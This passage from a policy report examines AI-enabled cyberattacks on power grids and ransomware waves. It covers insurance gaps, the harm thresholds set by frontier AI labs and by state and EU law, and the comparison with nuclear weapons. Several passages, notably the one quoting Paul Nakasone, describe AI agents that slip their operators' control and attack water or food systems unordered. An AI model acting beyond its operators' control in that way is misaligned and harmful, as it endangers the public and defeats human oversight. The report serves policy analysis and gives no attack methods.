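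An exclusion for state-backed attacks is hard to apply if investigators cannot tell whether a government was responsible. It would be even harder to apply to an attack that AI agents carried out without anyone ordering it, because the exclusion might not cover such an attack at all. Insurers that want to avoid such losses would need to exclude them by the kind or size of the damage.

Even before the 2023 requirement, insurance would have covered little of the cost. Insurance Journal reports that insurers would pay $21.4 billion in claims in the standard Lloyd's scenario and $71.1 billion in the extreme one. Those payments would cover about 9 and 7 percent of the economic losses, respectively. Households, businesses and taxpayers would bear the rest.

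Without insurance, the risk also has no price. A company with poor backups may have to pay more for ransomware cover, which gives it a reason to improve them. Utilities and AI companies pay no premium that reflects how much they add to the chance of a regional blackout. In an article described by the Center for AI Safety, Daniel Carpenter, Feodora Douplitzky-Lunati and Arjun Purohit propose that the US government require insurers to estimate the cost of AI disasters, in a programme similar to the one for terrorism insurance. Insurers would have as little evidence as everyone else, but the government could compare their estimates and see where they disagreed.

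### Where companies and lawmakers draw the line

AI companies and lawmakers also have to decide which harms are serious enough to need special rules. The companies wrote their own safety policies first, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for leading AI developers. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found that every member's policy identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but acknowledges that thresholds for these risks can be difficult to set and evaluate.

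OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the highest published figure, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A $100 billion blackout would fall below the economic threshold but would probably meet the one for deaths. Researchers comparing death records attributed about 90 extra deaths in New York City to the 2003 blackout, which lasted about a day there. In a city of 8 million, that is about 11 deaths per million people. The same daily rate over GovAI's 700 million person-days gives nearly 8,000 deaths. The number could be much higher if water and medical supplies ran out during the week.

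OpenAI also requires a risk to be "net new", meaning an attacker could not have caused the same harm at the same cost with the tools of 2021. According to GovAI, the most capable states can perhaps already cause a $100 billion blackout. If so, such a blackout would count as net new mainly when a weaker attacker could cause it, or when AI made it much cheaper.

A ransomware wave would need more than 500,000 victims at the Sophos median of $375,000 to do $200 billion of damage. But OpenAI's safeguards also apply to risks of less harm than that. Its "High" level covers models that can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, because they could make existing kinds of attack much more common. The higher "Critical" level covers new kinds of attack, including catastrophic ones on industrial systems.

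Reaching a threshold does not necessarily keep a model off the market. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at that level, after strengthening its protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The thresholds may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August.

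Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the cyber level if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Because this definition is based on expected harm, a small increase in the chance of a huge attack could be enough, but it gives no figure in dollars or deaths. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the current version for relying on the company's own judgment with little external accountability.

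Anthropic takes a different approach. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect in July. The change log that Anthropic (2026) published in May for the previous version mentions thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research, but none for cyberattacks. Even so, Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking skills, so a company can act on a cyber risk without a numerical threshold. Since February 2026, the policy has also required regular reports that quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models.

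Lawmakers have set much lower figures. California's SB 53, a 2025 law for developers of the most advanced models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor and legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the law close to California's.

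California's definition covers a cyberattack, extortion or theft only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight. It probably excludes AI-orchestrated attacks in which people made the main decisions, such as the Chinese spying campaign of 2025. The most capable attackers are likely to keep people in charge, so the law may not cover the grid attacks that are most likely to succeed.

Most of the cost of a blackout is lost business, which might not count as property damage if no equipment broke. The threshold of 50 deaths is easier to reach. At the New York rate, a one-day blackout affecting about 4.5 million people would be enough.

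The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act. It lists large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, but it gives no dollar figure for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises how the company meets the code.

| | Threshold | $100 billion grid attack | Ransomware wave |
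|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Probably covered, because of the deaths | Too small for "severe harm", but the High level covers models that could cause it |
| Google DeepMind | Expected harm at "severe scale", with no figure | Probably covered | Depends on how the company defines "severe" |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in its May change log | No fixed rule | No fixed rule |
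| California and New York | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Covered only if the AI acted without meaningful human oversight | Covered only if it also counts as a single incident |
| EU code | Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Covered | Probably covered if large enough |

A ransomware wave would reach California's $1 billion threshold with about 2,700 victims at the Sophos median recovery cost, if recovery costs count as property damage. A court would have to decide whether thousands of break-ins by copies of one agent are a single incident. That decision matters because AI is more likely to cause a billion dollars of damage through many small crimes than through one large one.

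### The comparison with weapons of mass destruction

Some experts put the worst cyberattacks in the same class as nuclear weapons. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, told Axios that an AI attack could paralyse a country like "several nuclear bombs". The Center for AI Safety argues that an AI able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish could effectively be a new superweapon. It adds that such an AI might be easier to obtain than a nuclear weapon, and that this could upset the balance of power between countries.

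The comparison exaggerates the likely number of deaths. Nearly 8,000 deaths from a week-long blackout would be a national disaster, but the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 70,000 people. A blackout also leaves buildings and most machinery intact. Engineers would be trying to restore power from the first hour, and the death toll would depend greatly on how soon they did.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works better as an argument about access. Governments have limited the number of nuclear powers partly by controlling uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. Nobody can control copies of an open-weight model this way. If an AI agent could carry out nearly all of a grid attack by itself, the number of possible attackers might grow much faster than the number of nuclear powers ever has.

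Nuclear deterrence also assumes that somebody decides to attack. The experts Axios interviewed tended to think that accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate strike. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, described a group that loses control of its AI agents, which then attack something poorly protected, such as a water system or the food supply. Threatening retaliation would not prevent such an accident. But an attack on these weak targets seems more likely to cause a local emergency than a national one.

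### The case for attending to common harms

Former CISA director Jen Easterly expects a "quiet evolution of familiar tactics" instead of a dramatic new kind of attack. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, expects even a very large attack to hit one industry or a few targets, because an attacker would gain little by using its best tools on everything. Their forecasts support a wider objection that planning for one spectacular disaster can draw money and attention away from harms that are already happening. The issue of Axios' newsletter that carried these forecasts also reported that ransomware had closed all the clinics of the University of Mississippi's hospital system.

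The objection is strongest when money is limited and nobody can measure the larger risk. Suppose a $100 million programme would reduce the chance of a $100 billion attack by a tenth. If the yearly chance is 0.5 percent, the programme prevents $50 million of expected loss a year and pays for itself in two years. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it takes ten years. Nobody can tell which figure is right, but a hospital that improves its backups can test within a week whether they work.

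A $100 billion loss is also less exceptional than it sounds. It is about 0.3 percent of annual US economic output, and Hurricanes Katrina and Harvey each did more damage. The country recovered from both. A cyberattack would differ mainly in that the attacker might strike again during the recovery.

People who worry about extreme harms can reply that common ones already attract spending on protection. Ransomware victims pay for better security, insurers demand it, and security companies profit from selling it. A utility has much less reason to protect itself against a regional blackout, since it would bear only a small part of the cost. Protection against blackouts may therefore be underfunded even if newspapers write about the risk constantly.

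The two sides disagree more about the reasons for acting than about what to do. Replacing default passwords, separating control networks from office networks and keeping offline backups help against both lone criminals and hostile governments. Project Watershed 250, a six-month US government pilot in Texas, looks for security flaws at water facilities and could expand nationwide. It would be worth doing even if nobody attempted a catastrophic attack. The decision is harder for measures that only the risk of a catastrophe would justify, such as stockpiling large numbers of custom-built transformers or halting development of a useful AI model.
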